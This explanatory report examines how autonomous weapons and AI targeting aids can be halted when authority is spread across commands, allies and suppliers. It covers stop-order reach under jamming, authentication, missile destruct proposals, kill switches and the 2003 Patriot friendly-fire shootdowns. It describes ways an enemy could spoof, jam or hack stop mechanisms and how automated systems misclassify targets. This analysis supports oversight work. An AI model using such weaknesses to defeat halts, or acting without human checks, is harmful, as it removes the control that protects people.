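# Pausing or halting autonomous weapons and AI decision aids without a single central authority

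## What does it mean to halt an AI-enabled military system, and who can order it?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence in two main roles related to killing. Some weapons find and attack targets on their own after a person has switched them on. Some software sorts intelligence, proposes targets or drafts plans for officers, who then decide. Both can go wrong, and both may have to stop even when they are working properly, for example because of a ceasefire. Stopping them is partly an engineering problem and partly a command problem, because someone must have the authority to give the order and the order must reach every machine and office it concerns.

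Suppose a brigade commander learns that version 4.2 of a vehicle-recognition program mistakes farm trucks loaded with irrigation pipe for rocket launchers. Twelve of the brigade's attack drones are in the air running version 4.2, and two of them have lost link, so they cannot exchange messages with their operators. Sixty more are in depots that belong to another command. An allied headquarters runs the same version on its servers to mark probable launchers on a map for the staff who choose targets. The commander wants all of it to stop, but that takes at least four different orders, and a brigade commander has the authority to give only some of them.

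### Weapons and decision aids

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This definition follows the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on such weapons. No agreed international definition exists, as the Congressional Research Service notes in its *Defense Primer* (2026), and the American one is the most commonly cited. A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator has chosen a particular formation of tanks and the weapon only steers itself there. It is autonomous if the operator orders an attack on any tank of a certain model, because the weapon then selects each tank. The twelve drones are autonomous under this definition, since they are searching a valley for anything that looks like a launcher.

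The definition leaves open whether anyone can stop the weapon after launch. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) gives two contrasting cases. The first is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft. A sailor normally controls it directly, but switches it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track, and remains present in that mode. The second is an imagined air-to-air missile that nobody can overrule once it has left the aircraft. It turns on its own seeker, looks for a target with image-recognition software and attacks what it finds.

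A decision aid is software that sorts intelligence, proposes targets or drafts plans for a human who decides. The American directive applies only to weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) says the working description of an autonomous weapon in the United Nations expert talks also would not cover software that informs targeting decisions, such as the software Israel has reportedly used in Gaza.

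*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, disputes this boundary. It argues that targeting software should itself count as an autonomous weapon once it can choose what to strike and direct a drone to strike it, because the official test concerns the human's role, not whether the system flies. That seems right when the software's target assignments pass straight to a drone. The software is then part of a weapon, and anyone who wants to halt the drone should halt the software too. But where an officer still decides whether to fire on a recommendation, a halt also has to deal with what the officer already believes.

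A halt ends a system's ability to attack or to advise. For a weapon, the halt has to take physical effect, often within seconds, in a machine that is moving and may be carrying explosives. A drone in flight cannot simply shut off, so it has to switch to a safe state, meaning a substitute behaviour such as returning, landing or only observing.

A decision aid is far easier to switch off than an autonomous weapon, but switching it off achieves less. Suppose the allied headquarters installed version 4.2 on Monday and the program had marked forty launchers by Thursday noon. The allies have already struck nine of them. Eleven more are on Friday's strike list, and a liaison officer has copied six into a separate artillery system that doesn't record where they came from. Closing the program takes a minute, but it doesn't reverse the strikes or remove the other targets from the strike list or the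 artillery system.

### Four kinds of halt

The narrowest halt breaks off a single attack. An operator watching a drone's video sees it turn toward a truck and cancels the attack. This needs a working link, so it can't stop the two silent drones. It also doesn't fix the fault, so the same drone may pick out another pipe truck a minute later, and the operator will have to notice and cancel that attack too.

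Standing down a unit withdraws permission to attack from everything the unit operates, whatever software it runs. A brigade commander can order this for all the brigade's drones without first finding out which software version each one runs. But the order stops sound systems along with faulty ones, and if it also covers the brigade's automatic missile-defense guns, the people those guns protect lose that protection. Standing down a unit suits a local ceasefire, when every machine may be working perfectly but attacks still have to stop.

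Grounding a software version applies to every drone that runs it, whichever unit holds the drone. Grounding version 4.2 covers the drones in the air, the sixty in the depots, and any that other services or allies hold. The drones in the depots are easy to stop, but they are also easy to forget. A stored drone endangers nobody until a supply clerk ships it to a battalion that doesn't know about the grounding.

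The harder problem is that the systems have different owners. CSIS reports that each US service is building its own version of much the same command software. The Marine Corps holds a licence for the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon designated a formal programme in March 2026. The Navy and the Air Force have their own programmes, and the Army is pursuing another alongside its Maven contract. If several of these systems used the same flawed recognition model, it would have a different owner in each, and the officer who found the flaw in one would have no authority over the others. A central halt would be one order from one authority that stopped every copy, and the brigade commander in this example could not give that order.

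Withdrawing a decision aid means taking the program out of use and dealing with what it has already produced. In the allied headquarters, someone has to strike the eleven doubtful launchers off tomorrow's list, or get an analyst to look at each of them again, and someone has to track down the six that went to the artillery. The problem arises even with software that recommends nothing, because an officer who saw a launcher on the map this morning will remember it after the system is switched off. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) points out that systems that only give commanders a shared picture of the battlefield still influence decisions, as any information does.

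Each of these orders can fail in two ways. A system may continue when it should have halted (a missed stop), or halt when it should have continued, through error or enemy action (a false stop). Military policy does not treat false stops as harmless. The U.S. Department of Defense defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the objectives of the mission, which rules out removing the risk by never attacking anything. The same definition lists jamming and spoofing (feeding a system false signals) among the causes of failure. An enemy who learned how to trigger a halt would have an easy defence against the weapon.

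How long a halt lasts is a separate choice. A pause is a halt with a stated condition for lifting it. For example, a force might stop attacks on vehicles until version 4.3 can tell pipe trucks from launchers on an agreed set of test images. A permanent withdrawal has no such condition, and the force deletes the version or scraps the weapon. An order to stop "until further notice" is a halt but not a pause, because it sets no condition for lifting the halt. Units that want the system back will press for its return, and nobody can tell them what would count as fixing it.

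There are also milder remedies than a halt. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's June order on AI in national security, defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. For the brigade, corrective action could mean taking launchers off the list of permitted targets but letting the drones continue to hunt tanks, if it still trusts the recognition program to identify tanks.

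### Who may give the order

An effective halt takes both the right to order it and some means of reaching the system, and these often sit with different people.

The right to order a halt normally comes from the chain of command, the line of people through whom authority passes down to a unit. In the example, the brigade commander and the depot commander are in different branches of that chain, and the allied staff answer to a different country. Authority over a unit's operations also doesn't always include authority over its equipment. Australian doctrine, as Hepworth and colleagues describe it, distinguishes command, which carries full responsibility and accountability, from control, which is authority over part of the activities of an organisation that may normally answer to someone else. If the brigade had borrowed its drones from the air force for a week, its commander could probably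 cancel their sorties but have no say in which software they carry.

The United States is planning a single four-star headquarters for its scattered drone efforts, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial capability. Its Pentagon-approved mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned forces at scale, and the wording includes no power to ground them. For now, a small Pentagon office coordinates strategy and investment, while the services keep most of the purchasing money and run the programmes, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

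Who can order a halt also depends on how much superiors delegate. NATO's declared philosophy is mission command, which Hepworth and colleagues trace back about 150 years to the Prussian army. The superior sets limits on risk and states an intent, which covers the operation's purpose, method and end state. Subordinates then act within that intent without waiting for further orders. This is one form of distributed command, in which several commanders, services, allies or cut-off units may each decide on their own.

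Acting on a commander's intent can help or hinder a halt. A company commander who is cut off by jamming and hears about the pipe trucks from a passing patrol can stand down the company's drones at once. The commander in the next valley can read the same intent, "destroy the launchers before dark", and carry on. Neither gets much help from an intent that covers only the enemy and not what to do when there is doubt about the machines.

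The US Navy has long used a related rule called command by negation. A subordinate takes whatever action the mission requires, keeps the superior informed, and goes ahead unless the superior forbids a particular action. The rule suits ships that are far apart and whose radio links an enemy may jam, but if an order to stop does not get through, the action continues. Under the opposite rule, positive consent, every attack needs explicit approval, so a broken link prevents all new attacks, including those that should go ahead. The choice between the rules is therefore whether to risk missed stops or unnecessary ones when communications fail.

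Allies keep authority over their own forces, so the brigade commander can warn the allied headquarters but cannot order it to switch anything off. The supplier, the company that builds, hosts or updates the software, may have technical access to many of the copies but no right to use that access to halt them. The White House has told agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

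### In the loop and on the loop

The usual terms for a person's role in an attack refer to the "loop", the cycle from finding a target to striking it. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. The Congressional Research Service calls weapons that need no further human intervention after activation "out of the loop".

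An operator in the loop has to approve each target before an attack begins, while an operator on the loop has to step in to stop one. If the operator is distracted, dead or out of contact, no new attacks begin in the first case, but they go ahead in the second. Supervising from on the loop is in effect command by negation, in which a subordinate proceeds unless overruled, except that the subordinate is a machine and can't notice, as a naval captain could, that the order has stopped making sense.

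Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the American directive in 2023, would drop the term "loop" because it suggests continuous supervision, which even ordinary guided missiles do not have. The directive does not require a human in the loop. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise before launch.

This is a persuasive account of responsibility. The officer who authorised a launch answers for it whether or not anyone could have called the weapon back. The account is much less helpful on the question of halting. The brigade commander launched the drones in good faith in the morning and learned of the fault at noon. Such news will hardly ever arrive in time to matter for a missile that flies for a minute, but it can easily arrive during a drone's hours-long search. It then matters a great deal whether anyone can still act on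 it.

American doctrine is moving toward less direct human control of AI systems. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved an unannounced revision of the doctrine US forces use to choose targets. A Bloomberg report that NDTV carried in June quotes a new chapter on the future of targeting, which describes an expected shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

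Both statements can be true, since the chapter is about the future and the official was describing the present. But the official's reply offers little assurance, because Horowitz had remarked a year earlier that senior officials sometimes cite an in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. The formal policy may also change soon. In June the White House ordered an update of the directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, though the Pentagon does not appear to have published one.

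The revised doctrine does warn against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of operations in their area. Under the older practice, a commander could meet much of that responsibility by withholding approval. When AI initiates actions, the commander has to notice the wrong ones and object before they are finished.

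## When can one central order stop every system?

Suppose the army in the pipe-truck example appoints one general with authority over every drone that runs version 4.2, and the general orders all of them to stop. Seven conditions have to hold for the order to work. Someone has to know where all the copies are. A link has to reach each drone, the drone has to be able to verify that the order is genuine, and the order has to arrive before the attack. The designers must have built the drone to obey and given it a tolerable safe state to switch to. Finally, no second authority can have the power to order the drone to continue.

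### What the order needs

An order to ground every drone running a faulty software version stops only the drones that somebody can find, and recent American policy makes them harder to find. In the Pentagon's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the services to account for small drones as consumables rather than durable property. Colonels may buy and test them, and troops may assemble their own from commercial parts. Hegseth also wanted software updates within hours and nightly retraining of AI models on each day's data. These policies suit a force that expects to lose drones quickly, but an army that treats drones as consumables knows how many it issued and has little idea which ones it still has. After a month of nightly retraining, the same fault could also exist under thirty other version numbers.

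The Pentagon's "Blue List" records which drones, parts and software units are allowed to buy, but not who holds them. CSIS argues that large drone forces will need software that tracks whose drone is where. The same software could serve as the inventory for a halt, at least for drones in contact with it.

The general also needs a way to reach the drones. Under Hegseth's 2025 memo, drones that a colonel has approved must stay on closed networks, separate from the Pentagon's own. Small drones also need not meet STANAG 4586, a NATO standard that, according to Defense One (2025), lets different militaries communicate with the same drone over the same control link. The general's order would therefore have to pass by phone or message through several headquarters to each operator, who would then use whatever controller came with the drone. The separation does protect the drones from intruders in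 the Pentagon's main network. In the Pentagon's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), Hegseth has since told a new drone office to set and enforce interoperability rules for all the department's unmanned systems.

A drone has to verify that a stop order is genuine, because otherwise the enemy could send one. Nuclear forces solved this problem long ago for launch orders. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, describes how the Pentagon war room adds authentication and unlock codes to a president's launch order and transmits it directly to the submarine, bomber and missile crews. An unmanned weapon has no crew, so its software has to check the order. If every drone stores the same secret password, an enemy who recovers a crashed drone may be able to stop all the others. A digital signature avoids this because the drone stores only a key for checking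 signatures, while the key for making them stays at headquarters. The order also needs a date or serial number so that an enemy can't record a genuine stop order and replay it in a later battle.

Even a genuine order may come too late. After someone notices the fault, the general must decide to halt the drone, the order must reach it, and the drone must react. If these steps take ten minutes, the order can prevent only attacks that were more than ten minutes away when someone noticed the fault. If someone notices it only as the drone picks out a truck, and the drone hits the truck twenty seconds later, the order will arrive after the strike.

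An order that arrives in time can stop an attack only if the designers connected the receiver to something that can prevent it. Some weapons have no receiver at all. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would require autonomous weapons to include methods for intervention or termination and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. If Congress passes it, the bill would settle how new weapons respond to an order they receive, but it would not help an order reach a drone whose communications are jammed.

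The general may also hesitate because of what happens after a system halts. If version 4.2 also runs in the brigade's missile-defence guns, the general has to exempt them or stop them one battery at a time while something else takes over, so a single order is no longer enough.

The authority behind a halt can fail after the order is given as well as before. Suppose the depot commander comes under attack an hour after the halt and issues the sixty stored drones anyway, believing that a local emergency overrides the general's order. The army's own rules may support that belief. For a central halt to work, the army has to decide in advance whose order prevails in such conflicts. If two officers can both send a drone signed orders, its software also has to be programmed in advance with which order to follow.

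### The arithmetic of reach

Radio messages get lost, so the general will send the order more than once. Let p be the probability that one attempt reaches a given drone, and suppose the attempts are independent, meaning that the failure of one makes the next neither more nor less likely to fail. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

chance of reaching one drone = 1 − (1 − p)^k

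chance of reaching all N drones = (1 − (1 − p)^k)^N

Suppose a general sends a stop order to 100 drones five times, and each attempt has an independent 50% chance of reaching each drone. Each drone then has a 96.9% chance of receiving the order. On average, the order will miss about three drones, and the chance of reaching all 100 is only about 4%. Ten attempts raise that chance to about 91%.

Reaching every drone in a larger force takes more attempts, but not many more. If each attempt has an even chance of reaching any given drone, ten attempts reach all 1,000 drones only 38% of the time, but fourteen do so 94% of the time. Each extra attempt halves the expected number of misses, so a force ten times as large needs only three or four more. If the independence assumption held, a commander with a good transmitter could solve most of the problem by repeating the order.

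Jamming breaks the assumption that attempts fail independently, because one jammer causes many failures at once. Suppose the enemy jams the whole area on half of all days, and messages always get through on the other days. A single attempt still succeeds half the time, but on a jammed day every attempt fails for every drone. The chance of reaching all 100 drones with ten attempts is therefore 50%, not 91%, and more attempts on the same day would not raise it. With only five attempts, 50% is far better than the 4% chance when failures are independent, but a failure now leaves all 100 drones hunting instead of about three.

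Local jamming is more likely than a blackout of the whole area. Suppose five of the 100 drones are in a jammed valley where no message gets through, while each attempt reaches each of the other 95 slightly more than half the time. An engineer who averaged over the whole force would measure p at about 0.5 and calculate a 91% chance that ten attempts would reach all 100 drones, when the true chance is zero. The five missed drones are also likely to matter most, because an enemy places jammers around what it wants to protect, which is also where attack drones go.

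Sending the order by several routes helps if the routes fail for different reasons. A hill that blocks a ground radio signal doesn't block a satellite link, and a relay aircraft may get the order through when a jammer blocks both. The general can also wait for the drones to fly out of the jammed valley and try again, but if the attack is five minutes away, one try a minute allows about five tries.

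### What the commander can still know

The general will want to know whether the order worked, so each drone should reply. Replies can get lost too, which creates what computer scientists call the two generals problem. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy army. They win only if both attack at the same time, and they can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes to attack at dawn. The second agrees, but can't tell whether the reply arrived, and knows that the first won't attack without it. So the first general sends a confirmation, but can't tell whether that arrived either.

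No finite number of messages can make both generals sure enough to attack. Suppose some exchange could, and take the shortest one that works. Whoever sends the last message cannot know whether it arrived, and so must be ready to attack either way. The other general must then also attack either way, or else one army would attack alone if the messenger were lost. The last message therefore makes no difference, and the exchange would work without it. This contradicts the assumption that the exchange was the shortest, so no working exchange exists.

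A halt is usually easier to arrange than the generals' attack, because a drone can stop on the first valid order without knowing whether anyone else is stopping. The problem returns when each party will stop only if the other does. Suppose the brigade commander will stand down the drones only if the allies silence their artillery, the allies will silence it only if the drones stand down, and the radio between them is poor. Each will want one more confirmation before stopping. They can both stop only if at least one of them agrees to do so without being certain that the other will.

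If drones stop as soon as they receive the order, a signed reply confirms that the drone that sent it received the order and stopped. Silence is harder to interpret. In the earlier example, the general sends the order to 100 drones five times, and each attempt has an even chance of reaching each drone. Suppose a drone replies once each time it receives the order, and each reply also has an even chance of getting through. Headquarters then has a one in four chance of receiving a reply from a given drone in each round, so the chance that a drone stays silent through all five rounds is 0.75^5, or about 24%. Of the roughly 24 silent drones, about 21 have stopped and about three are still hunting, but the general cannot tell which.

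The general can warn drivers and friendly troops near all 24 drones, and keep transmitting. Radar or a patrol may spot some of the drones turning for home. If the drones carry fuel for two hours, all of them will be down two hours after the last launch, even if no message got through. If their permission to attack expires unless someone renews it, the general can be sure even sooner that they won't attack.

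### Bombers, missiles and test rockets

During the Cold War, the US Strategic Air Command could send nuclear bombers toward the Soviet Union before anyone had decided on war. The crews flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a valid coded order to continue. The flight took hours, the crews could check codes, and turning back wasted little more than fuel. Most importantly, a bomber with a dead radio went home, so commanders didn't have to reach every aircraft to prevent an attack. Lost messages would have produced false stops, with some bombers turning back after the president had ordered war.

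A ballistic missile reaches its target in about half an hour, and nobody can recall or destroy it on the way, though it is technically possible to build in a self-destruct device. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the writer Eric Schlosser, who found that test missiles usually carried explosives that an officer could set off by remote control if the missile flew off course. Strategic Air Command refused to add these explosives to operational missiles because it feared the Soviets might find a way to blow up all the missiles in flight. General Thomas Power, who led the command around 1960, objected that any recall or self-destruct device would let people with inside knowledge turn the weapons into duds.

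The physicist Frankel (1990) tried to reopen the question of whether nuclear missiles should be destructible after launch in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had promised in 1971 to make every effort to destroy or render harmless a nuclear weapon launched by accident, but that the US government had since deployed nothing to do so. He proposed that sensors detect every launch and report it to a control centre. If the launch was unauthorised, officers there would send a coded signal by satellite to destroy the warhead while it was still far above the earth. The satellite transmitter would need about 12 watts of power.

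Frankel thought that disarming the warhead, though cheaper, wouldn't be enough, because the country under threat would still see a missile coming and might retaliate. That country would have to be able to see the weapon destroyed. One option he gave was to set off the warhead at very low yield near the top of its path, where X-ray detectors could confirm the explosion. For cruise missiles, which are much more like drones, he suggested a milder remedy in which the missile could disarm itself, turn toward an empty stretch of ocean and climb high enough for others to see it.

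Most of the paper answers Power's kind of objection. The destruct code would be a random 32-bit number, one of about four billion possibilities, and the missile would accept only a few tries. An enemy with 100 guesses would have about one chance in 43 million of finding it. Frankel proposed protecting the codes from theft by storing them at separate sites, or by splitting each code so that several centres had to combine their parts. He added a "disable code" that would permanently switch off the destruct mechanism once a president had irrevocably decided to attack.

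The disable code addresses the fear of enemy interference, but the system can then stop only accidental launches. If the president orders a launch and regrets it ten minutes later, the system can't stop it. That is acceptable if accidents are the only concern. A force that also wants to stop for a ceasefire, or because its own recognition software is faulty, could not use this design to halt attacks it had authorised.

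Frankel answered two other criticisms less fully. Retired submarine commanders told him that the device would make their weapons more complicated and less reliable. He replied that a captain's responsibility ends at launch, which doesn't address reliability. Others worried that leaders would "play chicken", launching missiles in the belief that they could abort them later. Frankel answered that leaders had shown little sign of such behaviour in forty years of nuclear history. But none of those leaders had missiles that could be aborted, so that history is weak evidence of what they would do with them. He also noted that the device would make it more credible to launch on warning of an attack alone, since leaders would have about twenty more minutes to check whether the warning was real. A drone commander who trusts the recall button may likewise launch on weaker evidence than one who has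 no button.

At a missile test range, nearly all the conditions for a central halt hold because the staff arrange them beforehand. Radar follows a single missile throughout its flight, and no enemy is jamming the signal. Engineers have fitted the missile with explosives to destroy it if necessary, one range safety officer has the authority to set them off, and the wreckage falls into an area the staff have cleared. Time is still short. In the third test of the Trident II missile, according to Frankel, the officer came within seconds of destroying it. In 1986, an officer used such a command to destroy the space shuttle Challenger's boosters after the shuttle broke apart.

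The range also explains why the same air force fitted destruct charges to test missiles but refused them on operational ones. A false stop during a test wastes one unarmed missile. If the Soviets had caused false stops across the whole force in wartime, the United States would have lost its ability to retaliate.

### One switch for every weapon

Some people would go further than Frankel and put a remote switch in most heavy weapons. In the summer of 2014, the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and three army divisions' worth of American equipment, including helicopters and Abrams tanks. American aircraft were soon bombing weapons that the United States had supplied. In *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, the law professor Zittrain (2014) argued that it was time to consider building weapons that could be disabled remotely. Apple had recently added such a switch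 to the iPhone, and thefts had fallen sharply.

Zittrain's Scientific American essay considers who could hold the switch. The simplest choice is the army that receives the weapons. The Iraqi government, for example, could then have disabled the tanks it lost. The supplying government could hold the switch instead, though Zittrain expected many buyers to go elsewhere. He even imagined giving it to the United Nations Security Council. Vetoes would usually block its use, but when the members agreed, as they did on the arms embargo against al-Qaeda, a vote could disarm a group without military action.

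This argument is strong for equipment that an enemy has already captured. The owner has lost the tank anyway, so a false stop does the owner no harm. But the same switch is inside every tank the owner still has. Zittrain called the risk that an enemy might hack the switch an even bigger concern than the risk that it might fail. He made the related point that tanks start without a key because soldiers lose keys in battle.

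A central stop order also needs a communication link to each weapon. Asked in Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?* what would replace phone masts on a battlefield, Zittrain pointed to remotely piloted drones, which already depend on a base that may be thousands of miles away. But a captor can remove a tank's antenna, which defeats the switch if the tank works without a signal. If the tank is instead built to stop when it loses the signal, anyone with a jammer can stop tanks that haven't been captured. A reader who commented on Schneier's *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014), a blog post about Zittrain's essay, made a similar point about missiles that work only in a permitted area. Jammers that block satellite navigation already cost as little as a couple of hundred dollars.

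Another reader there thought that a new way for hackers to get in was a greater danger than the capture of equipment. The danger grows with the number of weapons that share one switch, because an enemy will spend far more to break a switch that stops an army than one that stops a platoon. Suppose an enemy has a 1% chance each year of stealing any given key. With one key for 1,000 drones, the owner has a 1% chance each year of losing all of them at once. With ten keys for 100 drones each, the expected loss is still ten drones a year, and the chance that at least one key is stolen rises to almost 10%, but the enemy would have to steal all ten to stop the whole force. Dividing the keys therefore makes losing every drone much less likely without changing the average loss, provided that the thefts are independent. If all 1,000 drones use the same receiver software, an enemy who finds a flaw in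 it can stop them all, regardless of the number of keys.

The extra cost of a kill switch is a weaker objection than it used to be. Modern Diplomacy's *The Programmable Diplomatic Kill Switch* (2017) acknowledges that critics call such switches costly and even a security risk, but argues that the price matters less for large strategic drones than for shoulder-fired missiles. That is fair for an expensive aircraft that already has a satellite link and sophisticated encryption, but less persuasive for the disposable drones that Hegseth wants in every squad.

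Zittrain also worried that the switches might do harm even if they worked. Governments that believed they could disable weapons later might sell more of them now, and if the recipients learned to bypass the switches, the world would be worse off. This resembles the worry about leaders playing chicken with missiles they could abort.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The US president can order all the country's own weapons to stop. The order would pass through the defence secretary to the combatant commanders, the officers in charge of operations in each region. No single office below that level both oversees all the drones and has the authority to halt them in use. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, might look like such an office.

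The new US autonomous warfare command mainly handles supply. According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), Hegseth presented it as a remedy for a purchasing system that can't keep up with changes on the battlefield. Ryan (2026), in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the founding memo gives the command its own manpower, budget and purchasing authority, and that it will support the existing regional commands. So if the twelve drones were flying in the Pacific, the Pacific commander would be in charge of them. In a letter of 19 October, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the command's planners also promised to let each theatre "build its own mix" of equipment. That makes sense for fighting in places as different as Europe and the Pacific, but any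 central order will have to reach more kinds of machine.

The command's approved mission does not include the power to ground drones, and the other published plans do not add it. The closest power belongs to the drone office now preparing the command. Hegseth's memo of June 2026 lets that office "halt the fielding of any system", meaning its issue to the forces, as far as the law allows. The office could presumably stop further deliveries of drones with version 4.2, but not ground the twelve in the air, because its authority to direct other organisations "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces".

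The office does not cover every drone either. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Consolidates Unmanned Systems Under New Portfolio Manager* lists several programmes that Hegseth left out, including the Navy's MQ-25 tanker and the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet drones meant to fly alongside fighters.

The office's more routine powers may matter more for halting. It sets safety certification standards for the drones in its portfolio, and it had 90 days from its director's appointment to identify all existing programmes that belong there. It could refuse to certify any drone that can't recognise a common, signed stop order. Hegseth doesn't ask for this in his memo, and a list of programmes wouldn't identify each drone. But such a standard would meet two of the conditions for a central halt, authentication and a machine built to obey, before anyone had to decide who gives the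 order.

Congress could give the command a larger role. Section 917 of the Senate committee's bill would create a similar headquarters responsible for all functions relating to robotic and autonomous systems, including their "operational employment through other combatant commands". The Air & Space Forces Association objects in its *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) that this would separate the drones from the commanders responsible for the fight and complicate their authority over targets and communications. The association's concern was speed in combat, but the objection also applies to halts. If the drone headquarters grounds version 4.2 and the Pacific commander needs it that night, the bill doesn't make clear whose order the squadron should follow. But a headquarters with authority over drones in every region could ground a faulty version everywhere without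 asking each commander in turn, which is what the general in the example was trying to do.

Congress's agreement is far from certain. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about support for the command, and the National Law Review notes that only the Senate's version of the bill contains section 917. The president can create the command without new legislation, though the special budget and purchasing powers may need it. According to the planning memo Vincent obtained, the defence secretary can delegate the authorities he already has if Congress does not act. Hegseth could probably delegate a power to ground drones in the same way, but the memo's milestones for the coming months cover career fields, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander.

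## Do people stop automated weapons in time?

To halt an automated weapon, someone has to notice that something is wrong, have the authority to act or a quick way to reach someone who does, and have enough time before the weapon fires. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) measures the danger of an autonomous system partly by the time between the start of a failure and its correction. Some of that time is spent on communications and some on recognizing that the system is misbehaving.

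In the pipe-truck example, recognising the mistake could easily take longer than sending the order to halt. Suppose each of the twelve drones wrongly attacks a truck once an hour on average, which makes one wrong attack every five minutes across the group. If the staff need twenty minutes to realise that the burning vehicles are not launchers, and one more minute to halt the drones, the drones will hit about four trucks in the meantime, and a faster radio would save hardly any of them.

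### The Tornado

The Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and the crew see the classifications as icons on a screen (MIT Technology Review). *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s, explains the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the crew must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the crew halts it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

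On the night of 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that had just begun its descent towards its base, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic IFF ("identification friend or foe") challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

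The Patriot computer's rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world, and the descending Tornado fitted them. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The Patriot battery could have tried a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes.

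The crew could have waited, and the British board of inquiry concluded that the computer would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They could also have asked someone with a wider view of the airspace, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. After firing, they could have aborted the missile, but they had seen nothing on the screen that gave them a reason to.

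Scharre says that the battery was in semi-automatic mode. If so, a human in the loop, the safeguard many people want for autonomous weapons, approved the attack. US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew had the authority to hold fire and a minute to do so, but they had no reason to doubt the symbol.

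The Ministry of Defence says that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that they practised on generic threats instead of learning to spot false alarms. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had weakened.

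### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told Patriot units to put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley says commanders apparently wanted a second look before the system fired. This was in effect a standing hold-fire order, and it had been in place for less than two weeks when a Patriot killed another friendly pilot.

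On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries under the battalion were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either didn't know the mode or forgot it under pressure. The missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White in one of the F/A-18s. According to Scharre, Army investigators never established why a missile fired at a false track hit an aircraft nearby.

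Central Command's official summary gives a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In that version, one battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which labelled it a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. Neither account says how many seconds the crews had in all.

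The disagreement matters because Central Command describes a mistaken decision to fire, while in Hawley's version nobody decided to fire. Hawley went on to lead the Army's study of how Patriot crews supervised the system, and his account explains why the launch happened when it did. Central Command's summary doesn't explain how two crews mistook a jet for a much faster missile. In both accounts, though, the people involved believed a missile was coming, and people who believe that will not order a halt.

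The second battery's report should have added less confidence than it did. Two Patriot batteries that run the same software and scan the same sky do not fail independently, so an error in one may well occur in the other. An officer deciding whether to halt needs information from a different kind of sensor, or from someone who knows where the friendly aircraft are.

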